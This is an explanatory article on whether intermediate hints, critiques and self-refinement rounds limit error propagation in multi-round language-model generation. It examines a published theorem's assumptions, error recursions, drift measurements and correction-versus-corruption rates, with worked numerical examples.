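# Do intermediate prompts and self-refinement rounds constrain error in multi-round generation?

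## What is multi-round generation, and what would it mean to constrain its error?

In multi-round generation, a language model produces a series of complete outputs, each of which becomes part of the input to the next round. A conversation with a chatbot works this way, and so does a program that has a model draft an answer, criticise the draft and then rewrite it. Because later rounds build on earlier ones, an early mistake can survive into the final output or grow. Developers and users therefore add hints, critiques and reminders of the task between rounds to keep the output close to what they wanted.

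In *Towards Understanding Multi-Round Large Language Model Reasoning*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematical argument that hints and self-refinement between rounds constrain the error that passes from one round to the next, so that the output stays within the bounds its users expect. Experiments can test this claim.

### How one round feeds the next

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. From the text so far, called the context, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one, the program appends it to the context, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete. This procedure doesn't distinguish checked text from unchecked text, so a wrong number the model wrote ten lines earlier becomes context for the next prediction, just as a number from the user's question does.

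Much the same happens between rounds. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that developers send the whole history with every request unless they use a beta feature that stores it. The first round's output reaches the second only as text in that history. Developers can also write an earlier reply themselves and present it as Claude's, so researchers can plant a known mistake in the history and observe what follows.

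Some systems pass on less than the full history. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, translate news articles from English into another language and back a hundred times, starting each round from the previous round's English. One article, translated through Thai, originally reported that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By round 10, the story had become one about a bus being fined $50,000. By round 50, the bus was receiving compensation, and by round 100 the money went to a small car that had collided with a rock. Later rounds could not restore the driver because the text they started from no longer mentioned one.

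Keeping the original question in the conversation gives a model more chance to recover from an error. But a model reads only a limited number of tokens at once, and as Xu and colleagues point out, anything outside that window can affect the answer only through newer text that preserves it. Recovery isn't guaranteed even when the question is visible. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the context and had models answer the same question again. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38% of their performance in mathematics and 40% in coding, compared with seeing the task without an earlier attempt. The effect may depend on whether the model is in thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites experiments by Sinha and colleagues in which errors in the history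 caused further errors regardless of model size, but not in thinking mode.

### One problem in three rounds

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a complete exchange in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, has to work out how much Christina spends on gift bags for a party. She invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not turn up. She therefore needs 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags at $2 each, so the right answer is $24.

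In the first round the model subtracted the four absent friends, which left 12 guests, and then multiplied 12 by 0.75. This counted the absences twice and gave 9 bags and $18. The model set the problem up wrongly, though every calculation was correct. If the next message had asked for the cost of a 50-cent ribbon on each bag, and the model had reused its count of nine bags, it would have answered $4.50 instead of $6 without making a new mistake.

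The researchers instead sent a fixed instruction: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." In the second round, the model critiqued its answer and correctly recalculated the order as 12 bags and $24. However, it wrongly identified the error as the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the question supplies. The researchers then asked for an improved answer based on the problems found, and in the third round the model repeated the calculation and answered $24.

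The same two instructions also turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, the shop sells four for $5, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 first gave the correct answer, $75. When instructed to find problems, it wrote a critique that multiplied the daily cost of $2.50 by 15 instead of 30, and in the third round it answered $37.50. The instruction presupposed a fault whether or not there was one. It does not always have this effect. In an exchange about the number of sheep in three cities, the model kept its correct answer of 260 through all three rounds.

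### Hints, critiques, reminders and requests to revise

An intermediate step is anything someone inserts between two rounds to steer the next one. A hint gives information about the solution, which may be right or wrong. For Christina's party, "the 0.75 already allows for the absent friends" would be a right hint, and "remember to take off the four who stay away" would be a wrong one. A critique names faults in the last output. A reminder only restates the original goal or constraints. A request to revise just asks for another version.

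These steps are often combined. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes a common three-stage pattern: an initial response, feedback on it, and a refinement that uses the feedback. Other methods skip the feedback and go straight to the new version. When the model writes the feedback itself, that feedback is both the output of one round and the step that guides the next. Self-refinement is a loop in which a model criticises its own output and then rewrites it, as in *Self-Refine* (2023).

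A model's critique of its own output draws only on the model and the text already in its context. Researchers call correction based on such a critique "intrinsic". Outside feedback adds information that the model did not produce, and Kamoi and colleagues list many sources of it: the result of running code, the output of a proof checker, a web search, a human comment, a stronger model, a known answer. A user who types "check that again" asks for a revision but supplies no outside information about the answer.

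Outside information can enter a loop without appearing in the text. Several early experiments on self-correction used the known answer only to stop asking for revisions once the model's answer was right. The model never saw an explanation of its mistake, but under this rule it could not replace a right answer with a wrong one, so Terry's $75 would have been kept. Huang and colleagues objected that gains under this rule do not measure a model's own ability to correct itself, and that anyone who already has the answer has little reason to ask the model.

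### Four meanings of "constrain"

Xu and colleagues write that intermediate steps keep outputs "within an expectation boundary". They also make a separate claim, that hints can steer the model to "the answer we want". The term "constrained error" covers at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it means | What an experiment has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Lower error | After a given number of rounds, the error is smaller than it would have been without the step | A difference between runs with the step and runs without it |
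| Bounded error | The error stays under a fixed ceiling however many rounds follow | A ceiling, and a reason to expect it to hold beyond the last round measured |
| Settled output | From some round on, the output stops changing or repeats in a fixed pattern | Later outputs that match one another |
| Output settled on target | The output settles, and does so at what the user wanted | A resting point that matches a known goal |

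A reminder can lower error without bounding it. Suppose a text gathers two factual mistakes a round without a reminder and one a round with it. After ten rounds the totals are 20 and 10, and after a hundred they are 200 and 100. The reminder halves the error throughout, but the total still eventually passes any limit. The translation chains show a somewhat similar pattern. A strict prompt not to add, omit or modify any detail preserved more of the facts than a loose one, but Mohamed and colleagues still judged distortion to be unavoidable.

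However, the experiment ran for only a hundred rounds, so it cannot rule out a ceiling on the error over a longer run. In one condition, with the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) close to zero, an English–French chain lost a little factual accuracy in its first two rounds and then held steady.

Outputs can settle without being on target. A model that answers $18 to Christina's problem in every round has settled, but it is wrong every time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found a less obvious case of settling. They had models paraphrase a text 15 times, each time from the previous version, and the outputs began to alternate between wordings. In a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, "safeguard" in round 7 became "protection" in round 8 and "safeguard" again in round 9.

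In mathematics, a fixed point is a state that leads back to itself, and a limit cycle is a closed loop of recurring states. The paraphrases came close to a limit cycle of two rounds. Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one two rounds before it, on a scale where 1 means identical. On English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. The alternation persisted both when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round and when they switched between four models.

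The procedure settles on those two wordings although nobody asked for them in particular, and the instructions affect how strongly it tends towards them. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models and found that the texts tended more strongly towards common end points when the instructions were open-ended than when they were more constrained.

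### How experiments measure error

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is the simplest measure. It requires a known answer to every question, and it can hide changes in individual answers. If Christina's and Terry's problems were a two-question test, GPT-3.5 would have scored 50% both before and after the critique, although both answers changed. An error rate also cannot exceed 100%, so calling it bounded is informative only if the bound is well below that.

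Where a task has no single right answer, researchers often measure constraint compliance, the extent to which outputs follow stated rules. This doesn't measure accuracy, since an output can follow every rule and still be false. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, used compliance to study drift, the movement of output away from the original goal or constraints over rounds. They asked models for exactly three bullet points in an academic tone and within a word limit, then sent requests that conflicted with these rules, such as one for a personal anecdote. In a sample run with a limit of 100 to 130 words, Llama 3.1 8B produced 118 words, then 170, then 160. A reminder of the rules at the fourth round brought the count back to 125. A program can count bullets and words, but a person or another language model has to judge tone.

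A third option is to measure similarity to a reference text. BLEU and ROUGE, two scores from research on translation and summarising, count the words and phrases that two texts share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of their meaning. The change from a driver to a bus would barely lower a word-overlap score, while a faithful paraphrase in new words may score poorly. For this reason, Mohamed and colleagues also used FActScore, which breaks a text into single factual statements and checks each one, in their case against the original article.

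Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares probabilities instead of finished texts. Suppose that a model has written three bullet points and that only two things can come next: the list ends, or a fourth bullet begins. A reference model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The model under test gives them 0.5 each. For each outcome, one divides the test model's probability by the reference's and takes the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the test model's own probabilities:

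0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

If the test model's probabilities move to 0.8 and 0.2, the figure falls to 0.04, and it is zero if they match the reference exactly. KL divergence depends on the order of comparison, so exchanging the two models' roles changes the 0.51 to 0.37. It has no general upper limit. If the reference gave the fourth bullet a probability of only 0.001, the undecided test model would score 2.76. KL divergence can therefore keep growing where an error rate would have reached its maximum, so it is more informative when it levels off than an error rate is.

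Dongre and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the reference model and estimated the level at which each model's divergence from it settled in the bullet-point task. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was about 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them, so the reminders lowered the divergence but left it far from zero. A divergence of zero would mean only that the two models agree, and a mistake that GPT-4.1 also makes would not show up in the score.

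## What does the theorem that hints reduce error prove?

Xu and colleagues make their case for hints in four short results near the end of a paper that is mostly about what language models can compute and learn. Using simple algebra, they describe how error passes from one round to the next, add it up over a whole run, and calculate how much smaller the total is when hints weaken the connection between rounds.

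### How one round's error enters the next

The argument splits each round's error into two parts. The local error, written η, is the error a round would make even if everything before it were correct. The rest comes from the previous round. The propagation factor, written γ, is the share of the previous round's error that passes into the next one. Xu and colleagues start from this inequality:

error in round r ≤ η + γ × error in round r − 1

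"Error" here means loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the expected one. The first round inherits no error, so its own error is at most η.

Suppose that η is 0.05 and γ is 0.8 in every round. The bound is 0.05 in the first round, 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.09 in the second, and 0.122 in the third. Each new round adds 0.05 and removes a fifth of the previous bound. A fifth of 0.25 is 0.05, so the bound levels off at 0.25. For any γ below 1, it levels off at η/(1 − γ).

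If γ is above 1, each round increases the error carried over from the previous round. With γ = 1.1, the bound reaches about 0.80 after ten rounds and 2.86 after twenty. γ can exceed 1 when one mistake causes several. If GPT-3.5 had reused its wrong count of Christina's gift bags to price ribbons, labels and tissue paper, one mistake in the first round would have led to three in the second.

However, γ can't exceed 1 when error means the share of answers that are wrong. In that case, γ is the error rate after an incorrect round minus the error rate after a correct one, and both rates lie between 0 and 100%. For example, if a model gets 65% of answers wrong after an incorrect round and 5% wrong after a correct one, γ is 0.6 and the error rate levels off at 0.05/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5%. Error can grow without limit only if its measure has no upper bound, such as a count of mistakes or a distance from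 the right text.

*H²R* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large this difference can be. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered three linked mathematics questions, using its own answers to the first two as hints for the third. It got the third question right 57.1% of the time when both earlier answers were right, 38.1% when only the second was wrong, 33.3% when only the first was wrong, and 23.8% when both were wrong. The gap between the highest and lowest rates, read as a propagation factor, is about 0.33.

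That probably overstates how much error the hints passed on. The model tends to get hard problems wrong at every stage, so some of the gap would appear even if it ignored its earlier answers. The groups may also be small, since all four percentages are multiples of 1/21.

### Adding up the error over all rounds

Xu and colleagues next define cumulative error as a weighted average of the errors in all the rounds. They then rearrange the terms so that each round's local error appears only once, multiplied by its total influence on that round and every later one.

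With three equally weighted rounds and γ = 0.8, a unit of local error in the first round counts as 1 in that round, 0.8 in the second and 0.64 in the third, so it contributes (1 + 0.8 + 0.64)/3 = 0.81 to the average. A unit of local error in the third round affects only that round and contributes 0.33. Early errors matter more to this average because they affect more rounds. For a user who cares only about the final output, later errors matter more, because a unit of error from the first round has shrunk to 0.64 by the third, while one from the third round counts in full.

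Xu and colleagues next give every round the same weight, λ, and show that the bound on the cumulative error then grows without limit as the number of rounds goes to infinity. They conclude that "eventually the answers [the model] obtains will diverge".

For γ below 1, this growth comes from a change in the weights. R equal weights that add up to 1 are each 1/R, so they shrink as the run gets longer. The proof instead holds λ constant, which turns the average into a running total. With γ = 0.8 and a weight of 1 per round, the bounds for 100 rounds add up to about 24, although none is above 0.25. With weights of 1/100, the same bounds average 0.24. As the run gets longer, that average approaches η/(1 − γ), which is 0.25 here. The bound on the average grows without limit only if γ is 1 or more.

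In their proof, Xu and colleagues also call η a "uniform lower bound" on the local error, but their inequality makes it an upper bound. The running total is guaranteed to go to infinity only if the local error stays above some positive level. For example, if the local error started at 0.05 and halved every round, then with γ = 0.8 and a weight of 1 per round, the total would never exceed 0.5.

Xu and colleagues add that the cumulative error stays within an acceptable range because real conversations have a finite number of rounds. This doesn't follow either. With γ = 1.3, the bound reaches 2.13 after only ten rounds, more than forty times the local error.

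### What a hint changes in the formula

Hints first appear in Theorem 6.4, the last of the four results. Xu and colleagues treat an intermediate step as lowering the propagation factor from γ to a smaller value, γ′, in the next round. They apply this description to self-refinement, discussion between several models, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning in steps.

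Each round multiplies the error carried over from earlier rounds by γ. A hint replaces γ with γ′ for one round, so it multiplies the result by γ′/γ. For example, suppose γ = 1.1 and γ′ = 0.5, with a hint before every even-numbered round. Without hints, a unit of error in round 1 would contribute 1.1⁹ ≈ 2.36 units to round 10. The five hints reduce that contribution to 0.046.

The theorem summarises this effect in a number called κ, with one value for each round in which an error can start. For errors that start in round i, κ is the average of (γ′/γ)ʰ over that round and all later ones, where h is the number of hints the error has met by then. The average gives most weight to the rounds where the error would have contributed most without hints. If κ is 1, the hints do nothing about errors from round i, and if it is 0.6, they remove 40% of those errors' influence. The reduction in the cumulative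 bound is the sum, over all rounds, of

(1 − κ) × influence without hints × local error

For example, in a run of three equally weighted rounds without hints, a unit of error from round 1 contributes 1, 1.1 and 1.21 to the three rounds, or 3.31 in total. With a hint before round 2, it contributes 1, 0.5 and 0.55, or 2.05 in total, so κ for round 1 is 2.05/3.31 = 0.62. For rounds 2 and 3, κ is 1 because the hint reduces only the error carried from round 1 to round 2, not errors that start later. The hint lowers the bound on the average error from 0.107 to 0.086.

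Xu and colleagues use the formula to recommend better hints, which lower γ′, and more of them, which raises h. Neither change can reduce κ to zero, because no hint has yet acted on an error in the round where it starts. In this theorem, even a perfect hint before every round (γ′ = 0) would leave each round with its own local error, η = 0.05.

A real hint might prevent the first mistake, as the right hint about Christina's absent friends, given at the start, might have done for GPT-3.5. The theorem has no term for this benefit or for the new mistake that a wrong hint could introduce.

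### When hints keep the bound from growing

Theorem 6.4 gives a reduction, but a smaller bound can still grow forever. To see when it stops growing, suppose that a hint precedes every second round, and let x be the bound after a hinted round. After the next round, which has no hint, the bound is η + γx. After the hinted round that follows, it is

η + γ′(η + γx) = η(1 + γ′) + γγ′x

A full cycle of two rounds therefore multiplies the old error by γγ′. If that product is below 1, the bound settles into a repeating pattern, with x = η(1 + γ′)/(1 − γγ′). If the product is 1 or more, the bound keeps growing.

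With γ = 1.1 and γ′ = 0.5, the product is 0.55, and the bound ends up alternating between about 0.17 after a hinted round and 0.23 after an unhinted one. With γ = 1.3 and γ′ = 0.9, inherited error shrinks in each hinted round, but the product is 1.17, so the bound still grows. Hints only slow the growth, so the bound reaches 2.13 after twenty rounds instead of ten.

| Factors (η = 0.05) | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Long run |
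|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8, no hints | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Levels off at 0.25 |
| γ = 1.1, no hints | 0.31 | 0.80 | 2.86 | Grows |
| γ = 1.1, hints in even rounds with γ′ = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 | Alternates between 0.17 and 0.23 |
| γ = 1.3, no hints | 0.45 | 2.13 | 31.5 | Grows |
| γ = 1.3, hints in even rounds with γ′ = 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 2.13 | Grows |

By the same reasoning, the product of all the factors in a cycle of any length must be below 1. With γ = 1.1 and γ′ = 0.5, a hint must come at least once every eight rounds, since the product is 1.1⁷ × 0.5 = 0.97 for a cycle of eight rounds and 1.07 for a cycle of nine.

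Meeting the condition only narrowly helps little, though. With one hint every eight rounds, the bound eventually swings between about 11 and 22, hundreds of times the local error. If γ is already below 1, the bound levels off without any hints. Hints with γ′ = 0.5 in every second round would then lower its ceiling, for example from 0.25 to 0.15 when γ = 0.8.

### What the proof takes for granted

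The proof of Theorem 6.4 relies on γ′/γ being no greater than 1. It therefore assumes that a hint weakens the link between rounds, which is most of what a sceptic would want proved. The same algebra applies to harmful hints. If γ is 0.8 and a misleading hint raises it to 1.2 in every second round, the bound rises from 0.25 to between 2.25 and 2.75. Only experiments with real hints, including wrong ones, can show whether hints help.

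The theorem also compares two upper bounds, although Xu and colleagues describe the difference between them as a reduction in the error itself. In the example with γ = 1.1, the bounds at round 10 are 0.80 without hints and 0.16 with them. If the actual errors were 0.06 without hints and 0.15 with them, both would be within their bounds, yet the hints would have more than doubled the error. A lower bound on the unhinted error would rule this out, but the paper doesn't provide one.

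A diverging bound is also no evidence that outputs go out of control, because Xu and colleagues assume that the loss has a maximum. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, they get this maximum by assuming that the model never gives the right token a probability below some small number. If that number is one in a million, the loss cannot exceed 13.8. With γ = 1.3, the bound passes 13.8 in round 17, and from then on it gives no information about the error, which could be anything up to 13.8 and could be falling. For an error rate, the maximum is 1, and a γ of only 1.1 takes the bound past it in round 12.

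The paper contains no experiments and never measures γ. It also doesn't derive the basic inequality from how a model works. The proof introduces the inequality by assuming Lipschitz continuity, which means that a change in the input can change the output by at most a fixed multiple. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues calculate such a multiple for the step from one token to the next, using the most that each layer of the network can amplify its input. They consider the case where this worst-case multiple exceeds 1 and errors grow exponentially with the length of the text. But they don't connect it to the γ between rounds, or calculate how far a hint or a critique would lower either number.

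The theorem proves only that if error passes between rounds in this way and an intermediate step lowers the factor, the upper bound on the error falls.

### An older result on compounding mistakes

Researchers studied compounding errors in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, well before large language models. The usual method trains the learner only on situations that the expert reached. After a mistake, the learner may reach a situation the expert never demonstrated and make further mistakes there. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the performance guarantee for such a learner worsens with the square of the task's length.

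If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, it can make up to about T²ε extra mistakes over T steps. The bound grows with T² because the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. For a 1% error rate and 20 steps, the bound is 4 mistakes, whereas 20 independent steps would produce 0.2 on average.

Mistakes can grow this quickly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. By the paper's formula, an error rate of 1% leads to about 1.9 mistakes in 20 steps and 6.4 in 40, so doubling the length more than triples the mistakes.

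The recursion that Xu and colleagues use gives exactly the same totals if η is 0.01 and γ is 0.98, so error can accumulate rapidly without a factor above 1. With γ this close to 1, the error in each step rises slowly towards a limit, here 0.5. While it is rising, the total grows roughly with the square of the length, and later it grows only in proportion to the length.

Ross and colleagues also proposed an algorithm called DAgger as a remedy. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to its training data. After enough repetitions, the bound on extra mistakes becomes uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total number of mistakes if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 2, the bound for 20 steps at a 1%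 error rate is 0.4 mistakes instead of 4. This improvement requires mistakes to be recoverable, because if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

The expert's answer is the closest thing to a hint in DAgger, because it gives the right action for a situation that the learner's own mistakes created. But DAgger trains the learner on that answer, and the learner then acts without help. A hint in a conversation changes only the context, so the same model can make the same mistake in the next conversation.

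DAgger can also let the expert take some steps during data collection, much as a developer can replace a model's bad reply before the conversation continues. In both cases the expert is right by definition. Self-refinement has no such expert, so the linear bound doesn't apply to a model that criticises its own work.

Some of the error that accumulates within a single generation may come from how developers train language models. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) proved that when no available model fits the data perfectly, any training objective in the style of next-token prediction can do worse than the best available model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to sequence length. Other methods could avoid this growth with unlimited computation. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Rohatgi and Block derived the amplification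 rather than assuming it, but their result is about training and does not cover hints between rounds.

### Attempts to derive the propagation factor

Many later papers use a similar recursion and also don't measure its main number. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) replace γ with a matrix, so a step can shrink an error in one direction and enlarge it in another. Whether an error grows then depends on its direction and on the product of the steps' matrices, which generalizes the product condition above. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* presents its version as an "analytical scaffold" rather than an empirical claim. It adds that checking steps and rolling back bad ones can limit error, but that neither guarantees that error shrinks overall.

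How errors accumulate depends on the choice of recursion. In Xu and colleagues' version, older mistakes act only through the latest round. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) instead lets every earlier error act directly on the current step, as might happen when the whole history stays in the context. If each step has a 5% chance of failing on its own and past failures add to this with a coefficient of 0.1, the chance of failure is about 12% at the tenth step and passes 100% at the 33rd, where the formula no longer makes sense. This recursion has no threshold at 1, because any positive coefficient makes failure more likely with each step. The paper offers the formula as an approximation and does not fit the coefficient to data.

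*Closing the Loop* (2026) derives how a correction changes the factor for language models that forecast series of numbers. The system estimates its current error and subtracts it from the next forecast. In the simplest case, with a single number to predict, this changes the factor from γ to γ − 1, so error shrinks as long as γ is between 0 and 2. For example, a factor of 1.3, which would make error grow, becomes 0.3, which makes it shrink.

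But a factor of 0.3 becomes −0.7, so the correction overshoots and leaves more error than the system would have had without it. Even in this simple setting, γ′ can be larger than γ. Any error in the estimate also goes into the forecast. Text adds a further difficulty, because a critique of an essay is not a quantity one can subtract.

*Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) derives the factor for an idealised transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The factor depends on the strength of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the context influences the next step. Apart from a correction term, it equals 2/√(1 + s), where s increases with the square of the attention strength, so it falls below 1 once s exceeds 3. The derivation covers an artificial setting, not a chatbot revising its answer.

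Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, came closest to measuring γ in working models. They studied how a change in a question's wording spreads through the steps of a model's reasoning. For a simplified attention layer, they derived an upper limit on γ that increases with the size of the vectors the layer processes. They then estimated γ for four models on three sets of questions by fitting their formula to changes in the models' internal vectors. All twelve estimates were below 1, ranging from 0.014 to 0.896.

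These estimates don't settle the question for hints, because they measure how sensitive a model is to wording within a single answer, not how much task error passes between rounds. They also rely on treating an upper bound as an exact prediction. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate of γ was 0.476 on competition mathematics and 0.014 on graduate-level science, so γ does not appear to be a fixed property of a model.

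A lower γ also did not go with more consistent answers. A version of the same model trained for reasoning had a γ of 0.879 in mathematics, but its answers varied less across prompts than the original's (0.158 versus 0.366, where 0 means identical answers).

In the same paper's theory, each reasoning step reads the altered question again, so the alteration enters at every step, much as η enters in every round. If C is the most that a step directly amplifies the alteration, the bound on the total effect approaches C/(1 − γ) times the size of the alteration as the number of steps grows. Wang and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning reduces the effect without removing it. But by their definitions, the effect after the first step is at most C times the size of the alteration, so the bound rises towards its limit as the model adds steps.

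*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar expression to bound the total influence of one error on all of an agent's later queries. The paper also proves that the accumulated distortion is unlikely to differ from its expected value by more than an amount that grows with the square root of the number of steps. However, the expected value itself can keep rising with every step.

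None of this explains why a hint should lower the factor. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), which studies prompts that contain worked examples, suggests one possible reason. It bounds the error of a multi-step answer by a weighted sum of the errors in its steps. A step's weight is larger when small changes to the prompt can cause large changes in the error.

Ambiguity is one source of such sensitivity. After "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA →", a model could reasonably answer with either the capital or the largest city. If the examples are Sydney for Australia and Istanbul for Turkey, only the largest city fits. By the same logic, a hint that clarifies the task could reduce the weight on a step. The argument gives no reason to expect this from a generic request to try again.

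It may not be possible to prove that a given prompt has a propagation factor below 1. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, argues that nobody can verify the mathematical conditions such proofs need for prompts that transform text, and that researchers have to observe the loops instead. In Tacheny's experiments, repeated paraphrasing drew a model's outputs towards a stable meaning, while repeated negation kept the same model's outputs from settling. If such loops have a propagation factor, it depends on the prompt as well as the model.

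Observations also have to measure error, not just how much the text changes between rounds. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly refined the abstracts of machine learning papers, making most of its changes in the first few rounds and very few after that. The differences between successive versions shrank, as they would with a factor below 1, but an abstract can stop changing while it still contains a mistake.

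## When does another round fix more than it breaks?

Researchers can only tell whether a step lowers the propagation factor by measuring it, which is easiest when every answer is either right or wrong. They can then score the same questions before and after a round and count how many wrong answers it fixed and how many right answers it broke. If each round fixes the same share of wrong answers and breaks the same share of right ones, the counts also give the accuracy at which repeated revision would settle.

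### The two rates behind a change in accuracy

Suppose that a share p of the answers is right before a round. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that the round turns into right ones. The corruption rate, k, is the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones. Wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total, so corrections add (1 − p)c to the accuracy and corruptions subtract pk:

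change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pk

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) describes this as an exact accounting identity rather than a model. The identity holds for any set of answers scored before and after a round, whatever caused the changes.

The starting accuracy matters as much as the two rates do. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models revise their answers without outside feedback. Two of the results, one on school mathematics problems and one on yes/no questions about a passage, make a useful pair:

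| | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 230 of 1,319 (17.4%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89.3%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 381 | 122 |
| Right answers corrupted | 44 | 159 |
| Correction rate c | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Corruption rate k | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Right after revision | 567 (43.0%) | 2,884 (88.2%) |

Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model corrupted its right answers at more than three times the larger model's rate, yet its accuracy rose 25.5 percentage points while the larger model's fell 1.1. The larger model began with about eight right answers for every wrong one, so even at its lower rate it corrupted more answers than it corrected.

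Accuracy before and after a round isn't enough to calculate the correction and corruption rates. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. As Reitich points out, the model could have corrupted 8 answers and corrected none, or corrupted 17 and corrected all 9 that were wrong. The correction rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%.

### The break-even point

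Another round raises accuracy if (1 − p)c is greater than pk. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)k gives

c/k > p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers for every wrong one. It is 1 at an accuracy of 50%, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a round has to correct wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it corrupts right ones to keep accuracy from falling. Since the correction rate c can't exceed 100%, any corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy from that level.

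In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng (2026) recommend revising again only when the "error correction rate" divided by the "error introduction rate" exceeds accuracy divided by one minus accuracy. Their two rates are c and k, so this is the same inequality. According to Reitich, Liu and Meng derived it independently.

Solving the inequality for p puts it in a form that is easier to use:

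p < c/(c + k)

Revision helps only while accuracy is below c/(c + k), where c is the fraction of wrong answers that a round corrects and k is the fraction of correct answers that it breaks. The smaller Llama model started at 17.4% accuracy, far below its threshold of 65%. The larger one started at 89.3%, slightly above its threshold of 86.5%.

The threshold also differs between methods. *AMTFV* (2026), which describes a system that checks a model's mathematics with tools, reports a correction rate of 18.4% and a corruption rate of 2.8%, which give a threshold of 87%. For an earlier method, ProgCo, it reports rates of 9.4% and 3.7%, which give a threshold of 72%. If these rates held for a model that starts at 80% accuracy, the newer method would raise its accuracy by 1.4 points and ProgCo would lower it by 1.1.

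### Where repeated revision leads

If c and k stay the same in every round, one can work out the accuracy after any number of rounds. Adding the change to the starting accuracy gives

accuracy after a round = c + (1 − c − k) × accuracy before it

Accuracy stops changing when the two sides are equal, which happens at c/(c + k). The break-even point is therefore also the long-run accuracy. Each round multiplies the distance from that value by 1 − c − k, so after t rounds

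accuracy = L − (1 − c − k)ᵗ × (L − starting accuracy), where L = c/(c + k)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this curve in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, using different terms. Their "confidence level" is 1 − k, the share of right answers that the model keeps, and their "critique score" is c.

For example, if c is 0.30 and k is 0.05, the long-run accuracy is 0.30/0.35 = 0.857, and each round closes 35% of the remaining distance. A model that starts at 0.60 goes to 0.69, 0.75, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.83 over five rounds. One that starts at 0.95 goes to 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.87. (If c and k added up to more than 1, accuracy would overshoot the long-run value and land on alternate sides of it, but Yang and colleagues did not find this in their experiments.)

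Accuracy can approach its long-run value from above or below, although Yang and colleagues call that value an "upper bound". Their experiments include both cases. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0% to 100%, accuracy converged on the same final value each time, so it fell from the highest starting points. Accuracy also fell when they asked the model "Are you sure?" on mathematics problems, because this prompt put the long-run value below the model's ordinary starting accuracy.

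Individual answers can keep changing after overall accuracy levels off. In the example, once accuracy reaches 85.7%, each round still corrects 30% of the wrong answers and corrupts 5% of the right ones. Each of these changes affects 4.3% of all answers, so accuracy stays the same. But about one answer in twelve switches between right and wrong in every round, so a user who asks a single question could stop just after a right answer has become wrong.

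Written in terms of error, this model has the same form as Xu and colleagues' recursion:

error after a round = k + (1 − c − k) × error before it

Here k is the local error η, and 1 − c − k is the propagation factor γ.

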